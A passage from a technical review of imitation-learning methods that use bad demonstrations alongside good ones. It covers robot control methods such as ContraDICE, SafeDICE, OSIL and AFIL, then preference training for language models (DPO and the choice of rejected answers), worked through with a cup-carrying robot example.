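F_k is the k-th wave and T is the length of the recording. Low values of k describe broad patterns and high values describe fine detail. The target φ_k is a weighted sum of the demonstrations' coefficients, with negative weights for the bad ones. The controller minimizes

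Σ Λ_k |c_k − φ_k|²

plus a cost for effort, where c_k now belongs to the robot's own motion and the weights Λ_k put more emphasis on broad patterns.

This is closely related to the squared two-anchor score because the controller minimizes a squared distance. If the good set has a weight of 2 and the bad set −1, the target is 2g − b, which is the best point of that score at λ = .5. In the cup example, the target shares are .50 for grasping, .86 for carrying level, −.37 for spilling and .01 for throwing. A share of time can't be negative, so the controller can only approximate this target with the closest distribution it can reach.

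In the main experiment, the task was to move a simulated cart so that a pole hanging from it swung up and stayed balanced, which is difficult for beginners. In an earlier study, 24 participants had each made three sets of thirty 30-second attempts. Kalinowska and colleagues took three good demonstrations per person from the last set and three failures from the first, then built one controller from the good demonstrations and another from all six.

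The controllers built from all six demonstrations kept the pole up for significantly longer than the participants' best attempts. They also kept it up for longer than the controllers built from good demonstrations alone, which were not clearly better than the participants. One participant's good demonstrations kept the pole up for 5.6 seconds on average, but the controller built from them kept it up for less than 5 seconds. Adding the failures improved that controller substantially.

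The method also got the pole upright, after about 20 seconds, when it was given three failed demonstrations and no successful ones. It subtracts the failed demonstrations from a uniform distribution, so the robot spends its time in states they did not cover. This works because the task has few dimensions and the failed demonstrations leave few other states to visit. Kalinowska and colleagues expect learning from failures alone to be impractical for most tasks.

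The task also suits subtraction because the target only limits how long the robot stays in a state. Every attempt, successful or not, starts with the pole hanging down, so the failures lower the target for states the robot has to pass through. The robot can still pass through them quickly. A method that penalized each visit might stop it from starting at all.

The abstract describes the comparison as using equal amounts of data, but in this experiment one controller learned from six demonstrations and the other from three. Some of the improvement could come from the extra demonstrations. A smaller test avoids this problem. A simulated robot arm had to wipe a table without touching an object on it, and learned from either five good demonstrations or three good and two bad ones. Over ten runs, the controller trained with bad demonstrations never failed, and its median success score was 100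 per cent. The controller trained only on good ones sometimes hit the object. The bad demonstrations were also only about half as long, so the mixed set had a shorter total recording time. This is better evidence that bad demonstrations are useful, although it rests on a single small set of demonstrations.

### Beating each demonstration by a margin

If the cup robot's owner knows that less spilling and less time are better, the robot can try to beat the demonstrations instead of moving away from them. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a score for this, called subdominance, in 2022. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) applies it to decisions about people, where the aim is to beat human decision-makers on accuracy and several measures of fairness at once.

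Each feature f_k is a cost, so lower is better. The aim is to beat the demonstration on every feature by a margin m_k, and the score adds up the shortfalls:

subdominance = Σ_k max(0, 1 + (f_k(run) − f_k(demonstration)) / m_k).

Suppose the careful operator spills 4 millilitres and takes 20 seconds, while the careless one spills 60 millilitres and takes 12 seconds. The robot spills 10 millilitres and takes 15 seconds, and the margins are 2 millilitres and 2 seconds. Against the careful operator, the robot scores 4 for spilling and 0 for time. Against the careless one, it scores 0 for spilling and 2.5 for time. The average across the two operators is 3.25. The robot would have to spill at most 2 millilitres and take at most 10 seconds to bring that average to 0.

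A bad demonstration can therefore still set a useful standard, since it is the careless operator who pushes the robot to move faster. Once the robot spills less than the careless operator by the margin, it gains nothing by spilling even less. This removes the incentive to keep moving away from the bad demonstrations, which is what makes pure repulsion fail. A demonstration that is worse than the robot's behaviour on every feature by the full margin has no effect on training, so nobody has to find and label it.

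One drawback is that someone has to choose the features and know which direction is better. The standard can also be impossible to meet. If no robot can carry a full cup 2 metres in 10 seconds without a spill, training can only produce a compromise between the operators.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) uses subdominance directly as the loss for reinforcement learning, without first fitting a reward. It starts from the idea that people often aim for acceptable results instead of the best possible ones. A run with zero subdominance relative to a demonstration is at least as good as that demonstration under every cost that is a non-negative weighted sum of the features. A person who accepted the demonstration should therefore accept the run, however they weight the features.

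A demonstration affects training only if the policy hasn't yet beaten it by the margin, and the number of such demonstrations gives an estimate of how well the policy will generalize. If 30 out of 100 demonstrations still affect training, the theory predicts that the policy will, on average, satisfy the standards behind at least 70 per cent of new demonstrations from the same source. This assumes that the demonstrations are independent and that training finds the best policy.

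The experiments used 100 demonstrations per task from a mediocre policy, plus a set from human players of a moon-landing game. The table gives average returns for the main version of the method, called MinSubFI. In these experiments, T-REX, which learns a reward from rankings, used the same features as MinSubFI.

| Task | Demonstrations | MinSubFI | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 116 | 198 | 199 | 200 |
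| Moon landing | 113 | 268 | 195 | 256 |
| Hopping robot | 858 | 1,470 | 2,657 | 601 |
| Running robot | 686 | 1,591 | 1,535 | 1,595 |
| Walking robot | 891 | 1,688 | 90 | 489 |
| Moon landing, human players | 173 | 193 | −310 | −254 |

Of the three, only MinSubFI beats the average demonstration in every row. The result with human players is the most relevant to people who collect their own data, but it is fragile, because the four other versions of the method scored between −487 and 6 on that task.

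Shah and colleagues also removed between 10 and 40 per cent of the demonstrations, starting with either the best or the worst. As the remaining demonstrations got worse, MinSubFI's performance generally declined less than T-REX's, except with the running robot.

Another measure is how often a policy was at least as good as a demonstration on every feature, relative to how often one demonstration was at least as good as another. MinSubFI scored above 1 in all five tasks with synthetic demonstrations. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the policy does the task well. On the moon-landing task, a version that learned its own features had the highest score of any method, 2.24, with an average return of −269. It often matched or beat the demonstrations on every listed feature but did far worse overall, so the features must be missing something important to the task.

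### The low end of a normalized score

Many of the results in this field use a scale on which 100 stands for an expert, and the low end of this scale is also an anchor. The formula is

normalized score = 100 × (return − low) / (expert − low).

Suppose a policy has a return of 3,000 and the expert has a return of 5,000. If the low anchor is a robot that does nothing and earns 0, the policy scores 60 out of 100. If the low anchor is a beginner who earns 2,000, the same policy scores 33. Both scores are correct, but they measure progress from different starting points.

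Between the anchors, this is the same as the distance ratio: the policy is 1,000 from the beginner and 2,000 from the expert, and 1,000 / 3,000 is .33. Beyond the expert, the two scores differ. A policy that earns 6,000 has a normalized score of 133, but its distance ratio is only .8 because the extra return counts as error. Normalized scores can also fall below 0, and those in Dong and colleagues' tables range from just under 0 to about 112.

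Moving the low anchor never changes how policies rank on a single task, but it can change how their averages rank over several tasks. Suppose policies A and B earn 3,000 and 3,500 on one task, where the high anchor is 5,000, and have normalized scores of 72 and 59 on another. If the low anchor on the first task is 0, A has the higher average, 66 to 64.5. Raising that anchor to 2,000 puts B ahead, 54.5 to 52.7, because the narrower range widens B's lead on the first task from 10 points to 16.7.

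A low anchor based on a few bad runs also adds noise to every score. If the beginner's true average could be anywhere from 1,500 to 2,500, the policy that earns 3,000 could score anywhere from 43 down to 20. Publishing the raw returns of the policy and both anchors lets readers recalculate the score with a low anchor that suits their question.

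## Training a policy to stay away from bad demonstrations

The owner of a cup robot may have plenty of recordings but nowhere for the robot to practise. Several methods can train a policy on recordings without new trials. Most of them compare visitation distributions instead of distances, but like the distance scores, they need something to limit the push away from the bad set.

### Subtracting the bad set from the unlabelled set

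*SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) starts with a small set of bad demonstrations and a large unlabelled set that mixes good and bad behaviour, but no set of only good demonstrations. Training becomes unstable under the obvious approach, which is to keep the policy close to the unlabelled data while maximizing its KL divergence from the bad set. The divergence becomes infinite if the policy does something that never occurs in the bad set.

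SafeDICE uses subtraction instead. If a share q of the unlabelled steps is bad, the unlabelled frequencies are a mixture of good and bad ones, and

good = (unlabelled − q × bad) / (1 − q).

The policy then imitates this estimate of good behaviour. Because q is unknown, SafeDICE sets it to the smallest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency in the unlabelled data to its frequency in the bad demonstrations. Any larger value would make at least one of the estimated frequencies negative.

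This works well in the cup example. If each operator recorded half of the unlabelled steps, the shares are .50 for grasping, .29 for carrying level, .20 for spilling and .01 for throwing. Spilling has the smallest ratio, .20/.39, or .51, which is close to the true q of .5. The subtraction leaves .50, .49, 0 and .01, which almost exactly matches the careful operator's behaviour. Grasping keeps its share because it is equally common in both sets. Jang and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate whenever the bad demonstrators often do something that the good ones almost never do.

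In practice, a classifier has to estimate the ratios, and relying on the smallest one is risky. If the classifier wrongly puts a single ratio at .1, then q is .1 and the estimate still contains spills in 18 per cent of steps.

A more basic weakness is that the method depends on the quality of the unlabelled set, because subtraction removes what the bad set contains and keeps everything else. Suppose a third operator joined the other two, each of the three recorded a third of the unlabelled steps, and the new operator spent half of every run throwing cups. SafeDICE would remove the spills, but the policy would learn to throw in 26 per cent of its steps. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) make the general objection in *UNIQ* that what remains after the subtraction isn't necessarily worth imitating.

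Jang and colleagues reported that SafeDICE was safer than four alternatives on simulated tasks, with no loss of return. Later comparisons have been less favourable. *DexDICE* (2026) reported that SafeDICE exceeded the cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks, and attributed this to unsafe behaviour missing from the set of bad demonstrations.

### Adding a good set

ContraDICE, the method that Hoang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a good set as well as the bad and unlabelled ones. *DualCOIL*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents the same formulation. Both minimize the objective described earlier, KL(d ‖ good) − α KL(d ‖ bad), where α is the repulsion weight. Written out, this is

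Σ [(1 − α) d ln d − d ln(good) + α d ln(bad)].

The function d ln d is convex, or bowl-shaped, and the other two terms are linear in d. The objective is therefore convex for α up to 1, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Convexity also lets Hoang and colleagues use standard methods to handle the task's constraints on movement. They chose KL mainly because other divergences don't generally make the objective convex.

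When α is above 1, the first term changes sign. If we ignore movement constraints, the best policy then puts all its steps into a single kind of behaviour. In the cup example, this behaviour is carrying the cup level at α = 1.5 and throwing it at α = 2. Throwing is equally rare in the good and bad sets, but at α = 2 the push away from the bad set is twice as strong as the pull towards the good set, so its rarity in the bad set counts for more.

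### Correct steps can lose out

A weight below 1 can also cause trouble. Without movement constraints, the best distribution is proportional to

good^(1/(1−α)) × bad^(−α/(1−α)).

At α = .5, this is good²/bad. The table shows what happens to the careful operator's behaviour as α rises.

| α | Grasp | Carry level | Spill | Throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .48 | .01 | .01 |
| .2 | .41 | .58 | .003 | .008 |
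| .5 | .18 | .82 | .0001 | .004 |
| .8 | .002 | .998 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Spilling disappears quickly, as intended, but so does grasping, even though both operators grasp correctly. The shares have to add up to 1, and the objective favours carrying level so strongly that every other share shrinks, including that of grasping, which it doesn't penalize directly.

A robot can't carry a cup it hasn't grasped. ContraDICE includes this kind of constraint by letting a policy visit a state only as often as its earlier steps lead there. Suppose each run lasts 100 steps and a grasp takes 50. Under this constraint, the best distribution at α = .5 is about .50 for grasping and .498 for carrying the cup level, with almost no spills or throws.

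But it protects only the steps that the task requires. Suppose both operators spend 10 of those 50 steps checking their grip, and the robot could skip the check. Under the best distribution, the robot then spends only two or three of those 10 steps checking its grip and the rest carrying the cup level. Both operators always check, so the recordings have no examples of what happens without a check. It is therefore worth looking for optional precautions that both sets share before choosing a large α.

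### How ContraDICE trains the policy

To train on recordings, Hoang and colleagues rewrite the objective around U, the pooled good and unlabelled data:

(1 − α) KL(d ‖ U) − E_d[Ψ], where Ψ = ln(good / U) − α ln(bad / U).

The first term keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour. The correction term Ψ acts as a reward for each step, and E_d is its average over the policy's steps. With α = 0.5 and a U that is half careful and half careless, Ψ is 1.04 for carrying level, −3.33 for spilling, and 0 for grasping and throwing.

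Two classifiers estimate the ratios in Ψ. One is trained to distinguish good data from U, and the other bad data from U. In the published pseudo-code, both take only the state that follows an action as input, so two actions that lead to the same state get the same score, even if one of them put more strain on the cup's handle.

Another network learns Q(s, a), the long-term value of taking action a in state s. Any choice of Q implies a reward for each step, which is the value of the action minus the discounted value of the next state. Call this implied reward R. The training loss contains the term

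exp((Ψ − R) / (1 − α)),

which can become enormous. At α = .5, a difference of 5 between Ψ and R gives about 22,000, so one badly estimated step can dominate training.

Hoang and colleagues avoid this with a lower bound. Because e^t is always at least 1 + t, they can replace the part of the exponential that contains R with a straight line. Each recorded step then has a fixed weight, exp(Ψ / (1 − α)). In the cup example, the weight is 7.9 for carrying level, 1 for grasping and throwing, and .001 for spilling. Multiplying these weights by the frequencies in U gives the same proportions as the α = .5 row of the table. The simplified loss therefore resembles ordinary imitation of that row, within the limits of what the robot can do.

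The bound is exact only when the implied rewards are all zero, and a linear function doesn't limit how large they can grow. Hoang and colleagues therefore penalize squared rewards to keep the rewards small. They also tried keeping the original exponential and clipping its input to between −7 and 7. This prevented numerical errors, but performance fell and the method failed to learn some tasks.

In the last stage, the policy clones the steps in U, each with weight exp(Q / β). The setting β controls how strongly the weights favour high-value actions. Many earlier methods first subtract the average value of the state from Q. In theory the subtraction makes no difference, because it affects every action in a state equally. In the experiments, leaving it out worked better, and Hoang and colleagues attribute this to relying on one network's estimates instead of two.

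Cloning limits how far the policy can stray from the recorded actions, because it learns only from them. It also means that bad steps in the unlabelled set always keep some influence. With β = 20, an action valued 20 points below another still gets 37 per cent of the other's weight.

### What the bad set added

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets from simulated walking, hand-manipulation and kitchen tasks. The good set was a single expert run, and the bad set was 10 weaker runs, or 25 for the hand and kitchen tasks. The unlabelled set combined all the weaker runs with expert runs, usually 30 or 100 of them.

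The table gives average scores on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100. SMODICE and ReCOIL reweight the unlabelled data to match the good set, while ILID keeps steps that lead to expert-like states. DWBC weights steps with a classifier, and Hoang and colleagues adapted it to use bad runs.

| Method | Data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Good | 2.9 |
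| Behaviour cloning | Unlabelled | 26.4 |
| SMODICE | Good, unlabelled | 21.2 |
| ILID | Good, unlabelled | 32.4 |
| ReCOIL | Good, unlabelled | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE with α = 0 | Good, unlabelled | 78.8 |
| SafeDICE | Bad, unlabelled | 19.5 |
| Adapted DWBC | Good, bad, unlabelled | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE | Good, bad, unlabelled | 94.1 |

ContraDICE had the highest score on 17 of the 18 datasets. The best measure of the bad set's contribution is the comparison with α = 0, which is the same method without that set. The bad set added about 15 points on average, but five datasets account for about two thirds of the total gain. On a task that involves moving a ball with a robot hand, the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1. On a door-opening dataset where the score was already close to the expert's, it rose by only 0.3.

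SafeDICE's poor result is surprising, because the unlabelled data mixed expert runs with bad runs, as the method assumes. One possible reason is that the expert runs were a small minority. If 97 per cent of the unlabelled steps are bad, SafeDICE has to recover the good behaviour from the other 3 per cent, and a small error in q can swamp it. SafeDICE also had no access to the expert run that ContraDICE used.

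The bad set was unusually informative in these tests because it came from the same source as most of the unlabelled data. Ten labelled runs were enough for the method to learn what most of the unlabelled set looked like. Many of the bad runs were also random or mediocre, so the results provide little evidence on whether ContraDICE can avoid a rare hazard in otherwise skilled behaviour.

ContraDICE reached its best performance on the walking and hand tasks with one good run and 10 bad runs, and even a single bad run helped it perform well. Without a bad set, it needed three to five good runs. Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five bad runs help about as much as one good run on these benchmarks. Someone with a large unlabelled set can pick bad runs from it, so getting them may take only the time needed to label them.

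The method also needed fewer expert runs in the unlabelled set than its rivals and got close to expert performance on seven of eight tasks. But ILID could beat the α = 0 version on the walking tasks when the good set was larger. Hoang and colleagues think this is because ILID discards irrelevant steps completely, while ContraDICE can give some of them a high weight.

### Choosing the settings without a simulator

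Hoang and colleagues varied α from 0 to .9 and found good performance over a broad range. They used .4 or .6 on 14 of the 18 datasets, with values between .2 and .8 on the rest. The original loss no longer works when α is 1 or above, so they tested those values with a modified loss, and overall performance was poor.

The results were more sensitive to β than to α on some tasks. On one hopping-robot dataset, the score rose from 7.9 with β = 10 to 20.4 with β = 15, 67.4 with 20 and 94.4 with 30. This dataset is a clear exception to Hoang and colleagues' conclusion that β needs little tuning.

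In a simulator, researchers can try several settings and keep the best one. The owner of the cup robot would have to let it carry cups to compare settings this way. The owner can use held-out recordings to check whether Ψ is higher for good steps than for bad ones, but not to find out whether the finished policy will spill. A fair test of a method for recorded data would therefore use settings chosen without running the policy.

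### Learning with no good examples

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2025), in *No Experts, No Problem*, consider an owner who has only a bad set and an unlabelled set. Their approach, like the one in *UNIQ*, looks for a reward r and a policy that together minimize

E_bad[r] − E_policy[r] − H(policy) + ψ(r).

The first two terms make the reward low for the bad set and high for the policy. H is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, and ψ penalizes extreme rewards.

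Unlike the classifier and the policy in GAIL, which compete, the reward and the policy here work together to widen the gap. With the best reward for each policy, the problem becomes maximizing the policy's distance from the bad set plus its entropy. (The proposition in *UNIQ* prints a minus sign before the entropy, but the objective above implies a plus.)

Neither term describes the task, which is a problem in the cup example. If ψ is half the sum of the squared rewards and there are no movement constraints, the best policy throws in 33 per cent of its steps, carries the cup level in 29, spills in 20 and grasps in 17. It throws most often because the careless operator almost never did. Entropy spreads the remaining steps over everything else, including the spills that the bad set was supposed to prevent.

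The unlabelled data must fill this gap. Hoang and colleagues first use it to estimate the average reward in the bad set more accurately. They weight each unlabelled step by the ratio of its frequency in the bad set to its frequency in the unlabelled set. If the unlabelled set is half good and half bad, a spill gets a weight of 1.95 and a level step gets 0.34. The weighted average equals the average over the bad set but uses many more recordings.

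In theory, this makes the objective independent of the quality of the unlabelled set, provided the set covers the bad behaviour. The finished policy still depends on that quality, because the last stage is weighted cloning, which can only copy recorded actions. For example, the policy can't learn to throw cups if no recording in the unlabelled set shows a throw. And if many recordings show a robot standing still, the policy may learn to do the same, because standing still avoids spills.

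Unlike ContraDICE's objective, this one is also neither convex nor concave in Q, so training may settle on a solution that isn't the best one. Hoang and colleagues nevertheless report that their method consistently beat existing ones on simulated robots with speed limits and on navigation tasks with hazards. *UNIQ* compares it with SafeDICE, an adapted DWBC, and methods that treat every unlabelled run as better than every bad one.

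### Copying skilled runs while limiting their cost

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) assumes more about the unlabelled runs, namely that they all earn high returns but vary in how often they break safety limits. The bad runs also earn high returns, but they break the limits by a wide margin. SafeDICE, by contrast, treats each unlabelled run as either safe or unsafe.

OSIL first learns step costs much as SafeMIL does, by assuming that bad clips have higher costs than unlabelled ones. This holds on average, though an unlabelled clip is sometimes just as unsafe. A second loss gives steps from the same short clip similar internal representations. Removing this loss raised the cost of the final policies.

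A network called a critic then learns to predict Q_c, the total future cost of an action. The policy minimizes

−log π(a | s) + w Q_c(s, π(s)),

where π is the policy, a is the recorded action and w sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is ordinary cloning, and the second favours actions with a lower predicted cost.

This allows OSIL to choose an action with a lower predicted cost even if every recorded action in some state led to a spill, whereas weighted cloning could only copy the recorded actions. The prediction may be wrong for an action that nobody took, though, and a policy trained to minimize predicted cost will tend to choose actions whose cost is underestimated. The cloning term limits this problem by keeping the policy close to the recordings.

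Burnwal and colleagues justify the cloning term with a bound on performance. If J is expected return, π_U is the policy behind the unlabelled runs and ε is the largest gap between the value of an action and the value of its state, then

J(π) ≥ J(π_U) − (2ε / (1 − γ)) √KL_max.

KL_max is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state. With ε = 1 and γ = .99, even a KL_max of .01 allows a loss of 20. In training, Burnwal and colleagues replace the largest divergence with the average, which is easier to calculate but can stay small despite a large deviation in a rare state.

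The penalty weight w adjusts automatically. It grows to 2.7 times its base value if the policy's actions have a predicted cost 1 higher than the recorded actions, and falls to 37 per cent of the base value if their predicted cost is 1 lower. The penalty therefore weakens once the policy is safer than the recordings, which a fixed α doesn't allow.

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three with obstacles or hazards. On both groups, OSIL kept high returns and was about as safe as a policy they trained with the true rewards and costs. SafeDICE did little better than plain cloning on most tasks. A method that ranked unlabelled runs above bad ones did better than SafeDICE but worse than OSIL.

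The paper reports a nearly 2.8-fold advantage for OSIL over the best competing method. This ratio is hard to interpret if it compares normalized costs, because the paper's cost scale sets zero at the reference policy's cost rather than at no cost, and a different zero point would change the ratio.

On one navigation task, Burnwal and colleagues reduced the bad set from 50 runs to 20, 10 and 5. OSIL still outperformed the other methods, but it gradually got worse as the set shrank. ContraDICE needed fewer bad runs, probably because its weaker runs resembled each other. Collisions can happen in many places, and five runs may show only a few of those places.

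### Steering away from failures at run time

The push away from failure can also come after training. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots that act on camera images and written instructions. Its method, AFIL, collects failures by running a pretrained model called π0.5. This requires some new trials, but they come before the training on successes and failures.

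Like many recent models, π0.5 produces a movement by starting with random numbers and refining them over several rounds. AFIL gives it two action generators, which share the part of the model that processes images and language. One generator learns only from successes, and the other learns only from failures. In each round, AFIL combines their outputs:

output = success − strength × failure,

where strength = s (1 − cos(success, failure)).

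The cosine is 1 when the two outputs point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The setting s determines how strong the push can get. Suppose s = 1, the success generator's output is (1, 0) and the failure generator's is (.6, .8). The cosine is .6, the strength is .4 and the result is (.76, −.32), which points about 23 degrees further from the failure generator's output than (1, 0) does.

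If both generators produce the same grasp, the strength is 0 and AFIL does not change it. This handles shared steps much more directly than a fixed α does. However, the cosine does not measure size, so the push may be too weak if a failure differs from a success mainly in speed or force.

In simulation, Zheng and colleagues trained on 1,500 successes, 1,500 failures and 1,000 failures that a motion planner had corrected. Each success rate in the table comes from 150 trials.

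| Task | Successes only | Plus corrected failures | Plus fixed push | Plus adaptive push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes | 71.3% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 84.7% |
| Stand a peg upright | 70.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 90.7% |
| Pull a cube to a target | 60.0% | 92.0% | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| Bowl on plate, spoon on bowl | 38.6% | 45.3% | 49.3% | 56.7% |
| Can and banana on plate | 39.3% | 56.0% | 59.3% | 71.3% |

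The average rises from 56 to 80 per cent, but 14 of those 24 points come from the corrected failures, which are good examples to copy. The adaptive push adds the other 10, whereas a fixed push would have added only 4. On the bowl and spoon task, the push raised success from 38.6 to 50.7 per cent even when the training data contained no corrected runs.

Pushing too strongly reduced success. Raising s from 1 to 5 lowered success at stacking cubes from 84.7 to 76.0 per cent, slightly below the result with no push, and success on the can and banana task from 71.3 to 66.0 per cent.

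AFIL also helped with unfamiliar objects and cluttered tables, although the corrected failures again contributed more than the push. When the robot had to sort unfamiliar fruit, it succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time when trained on successes only, 54.7 per cent with corrected failures added, and 64.0 per cent with the push as well. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, AFIL raised the success rate from the original model's 96.9 per cent to 98.4 per cent.

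The test on a real robot arm best isolates the effect of pushing the policy away from bad demonstrations, because Zheng and colleagues ran the same trained model with and without the push. The arm picked up a yellow cube in 25 of 50 trials without the push and in 46 of 50 with it. From one of the five starting positions, success rose from 0 of 10 trials to 8 of 10. The effect is large, but it comes from one simple task.

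### Matching the method to the recordings

ContraDICE is a reasonable choice for an owner with a few good runs, a few bad ones and a large unlabelled set of both kinds. A small α is the safer starting point, particularly if the good and bad runs share optional precautions. If there are plenty of good runs, Hoang and colleagues themselves recommend methods like ILID.

Without a good set, the choice of method depends on what the unlabelled set contains. OSIL suits runs that are nearly all skilled but differ in safety, such as recordings of experienced drivers, some of whom speed. SafeMIL, the earlier method by Burnwal and colleagues, copies only recorded actions, which may be preferable where an untested action could be dangerous. SafeDICE doesn't require searching for a repulsion weight, but it suits only unlabelled data that is close to a mixture of good behaviour and the bad behaviour in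 the bad set.

*No Experts, No Problem* makes fewer assumptions about the unlabelled runs, but someone should still watch a sample of them, because the policy may learn to do whatever they contain besides the bad behaviour.

AFIL is the natural option for a robot that already has a model of the right type and can fail safely while it collects data. If a person or a planner can correct the failures, the corrected runs should go into the good set, because such runs accounted for more than half of AFIL's gain in simulation.

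If the careful operator is still available, collecting a few more good runs may be more worthwhile than using any of these methods. ContraDICE reached its best performance with three to five good runs and no bad set. Without a bad set, the owner also wouldn't have to choose α.

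## Weaker answers as the rejected examples in language-model training

Language-model training also routinely pushes a policy away from bad examples. The policy is the model, the state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and a complete answer is a trajectory. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model clones example answers. Many then train the model on preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one.

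### How answers become pairs

The easiest way to build pairs is to collect answers from a stronger source, such as a person or a larger model, and a weaker one, and always mark the stronger source's answer as chosen. Nobody has to read the answers, but the label depends on the source rather than on the individual answer, as it does when researchers grade robot operators by skill. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) paired answers from Gemma-2-9B with answers from the weaker Mistral-7B. A model trained to score answers scored Gemma's higher in only about 70 per cent of pairs, so always marking Gemma's answer as chosen would contradict the scores in about 30 per cent.

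The main alternative is to sample several answers from one model and have a judge pick the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. For the cup robot, a fixed label would always rank the careful operator's run above the careless one's. This method would instead compare several runs by the same robot. The robot's habits appear in all its runs, so the chosen and rejected runs differ mostly in how well they went. But every prompt needs several samples and a score for each, and the pairs contain only behaviour that the model already produces.

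### A lower loss with a less likely answer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs without first fitting a separate reward. It uses the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training as the reward, and puts the difference between the two rewards into the Bradley-Terry model:

loss = −ln sigmoid(β (Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected)), where Δ = ln π(answer) − ln π_ref(answer).

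Here π is the model being trained, and the reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The setting β is often about 0.1, and a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference.

Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −10. Neither has changed yet, so the loss is −ln(.5), or .69. After some training, the chosen answer is at −12 and the rejected one at −20. The difference between the changes is −2 − (−10) = 8. Multiplying by β = .1 gives .8, and the loss is .37. The loss has improved, but the chosen answer is now about seven times less likely than before. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, and the loss doesn't measure the quality of those answers.

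Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, observed this in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They trained it for 100 passes over 1 per cent of a standard dataset, far more than usual, and the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. They attribute this to the logarithm being steepest near zero. If the chosen answer has a probability of .4 and the rejected one .1, a small change in the rejected answer's probability affects the loss four times as much as the same change in the chosen answer's, and the imbalance grows as the rejected answer's probability shrinks.

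Their remedy, bounded DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture:

λ π(rejected) + (1 − λ) π_ref(rejected).

With λ = .5, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, however unlikely the rejected answer becomes. In the example, its logarithm falls by only .69 instead of 10. The difference between the changes is then −2 + .69, or −1.31, so the update that lowers the DPO loss raises this loss from .69 to .76. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a dataset with one pair, the chosen answer keeps at least a share 1 − λ of its original probability if the loss falls at every step. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss for some of them rises.

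The experiments compared bounded DPO with two earlier remedies. One adds ordinary cloning of the chosen answer, and the other adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was at the start of training. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K tests it on school mathematics problems. Higher scores are better on both.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
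|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO plus cloning | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO plus penalty | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO ranks first in every column, but Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. On IFEval's strictest measure, it beats DPO by 14 of 541 prompts at both model sizes.

### How bad the rejected answer should be

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on different pairings of these answers. Their main measure was the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The model's win rate before this training was 12.7 per cent.

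When the best answer was always the chosen one, rejecting the worst answer instead of the second-best raised the win rate from 33.6 to 36.5 per cent. When the worst answer was always the rejected one, choosing the best answer instead of the fourth-best raised it from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent. Improving the chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so Pan and colleagues ran further comparisons to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 and 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen answers added only 0.8 and 1.4.

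Pan and colleagues found good evidence that the chosen answer matters more than the rejected one in their setting, but their results don't show that the rejected answer is unimportant. They report no steady trend as the rejected answers get worse, yet on the larger of their two datasets, scores on three of the five benchmarks rose with each drop in the quality of the rejected answers.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked for which of 200 samples from a single model worked best as the rejected answer. They scored the samples with a reward model and, for each prompt, picked samples at seven positions: the lowest score, the highest score, and five points from two standard deviations below the mean to two above it. They then trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings of these positions.

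The best rejected answer was usually two standard deviations below the mean score, rather than the lowest-scoring one. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing it with an answer two standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of 48.2 per cent, about 3 points higher than the usual method of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Rejecting an answer one standard deviation above the mean gave only 34.6 per cent, so a very small gap in score was much more harmful than a very large one. The pairs of highest- and lowest-scoring answers also had the lowest training loss, which suggests that the model could separate them too easily and overfitted.

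The rejected answer's exact position in the score distribution may matter less than the title implies. For developers with fewer samples, Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the worst of five random answers as a substitute for the one two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. This method still worked, and performance generally improved as they chose the best answer from more samples. These results suggest that the rejected answer should be clearly worse than average but need not be the worst available.

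### Useful and irrelevant differences

Two answers can differ in quality and also in length, tone or layout. Huang and Goyal's measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), estimates how much of the difference is useful:

DCRM = (sigmoid(r) − .5) / (e + p + 1).

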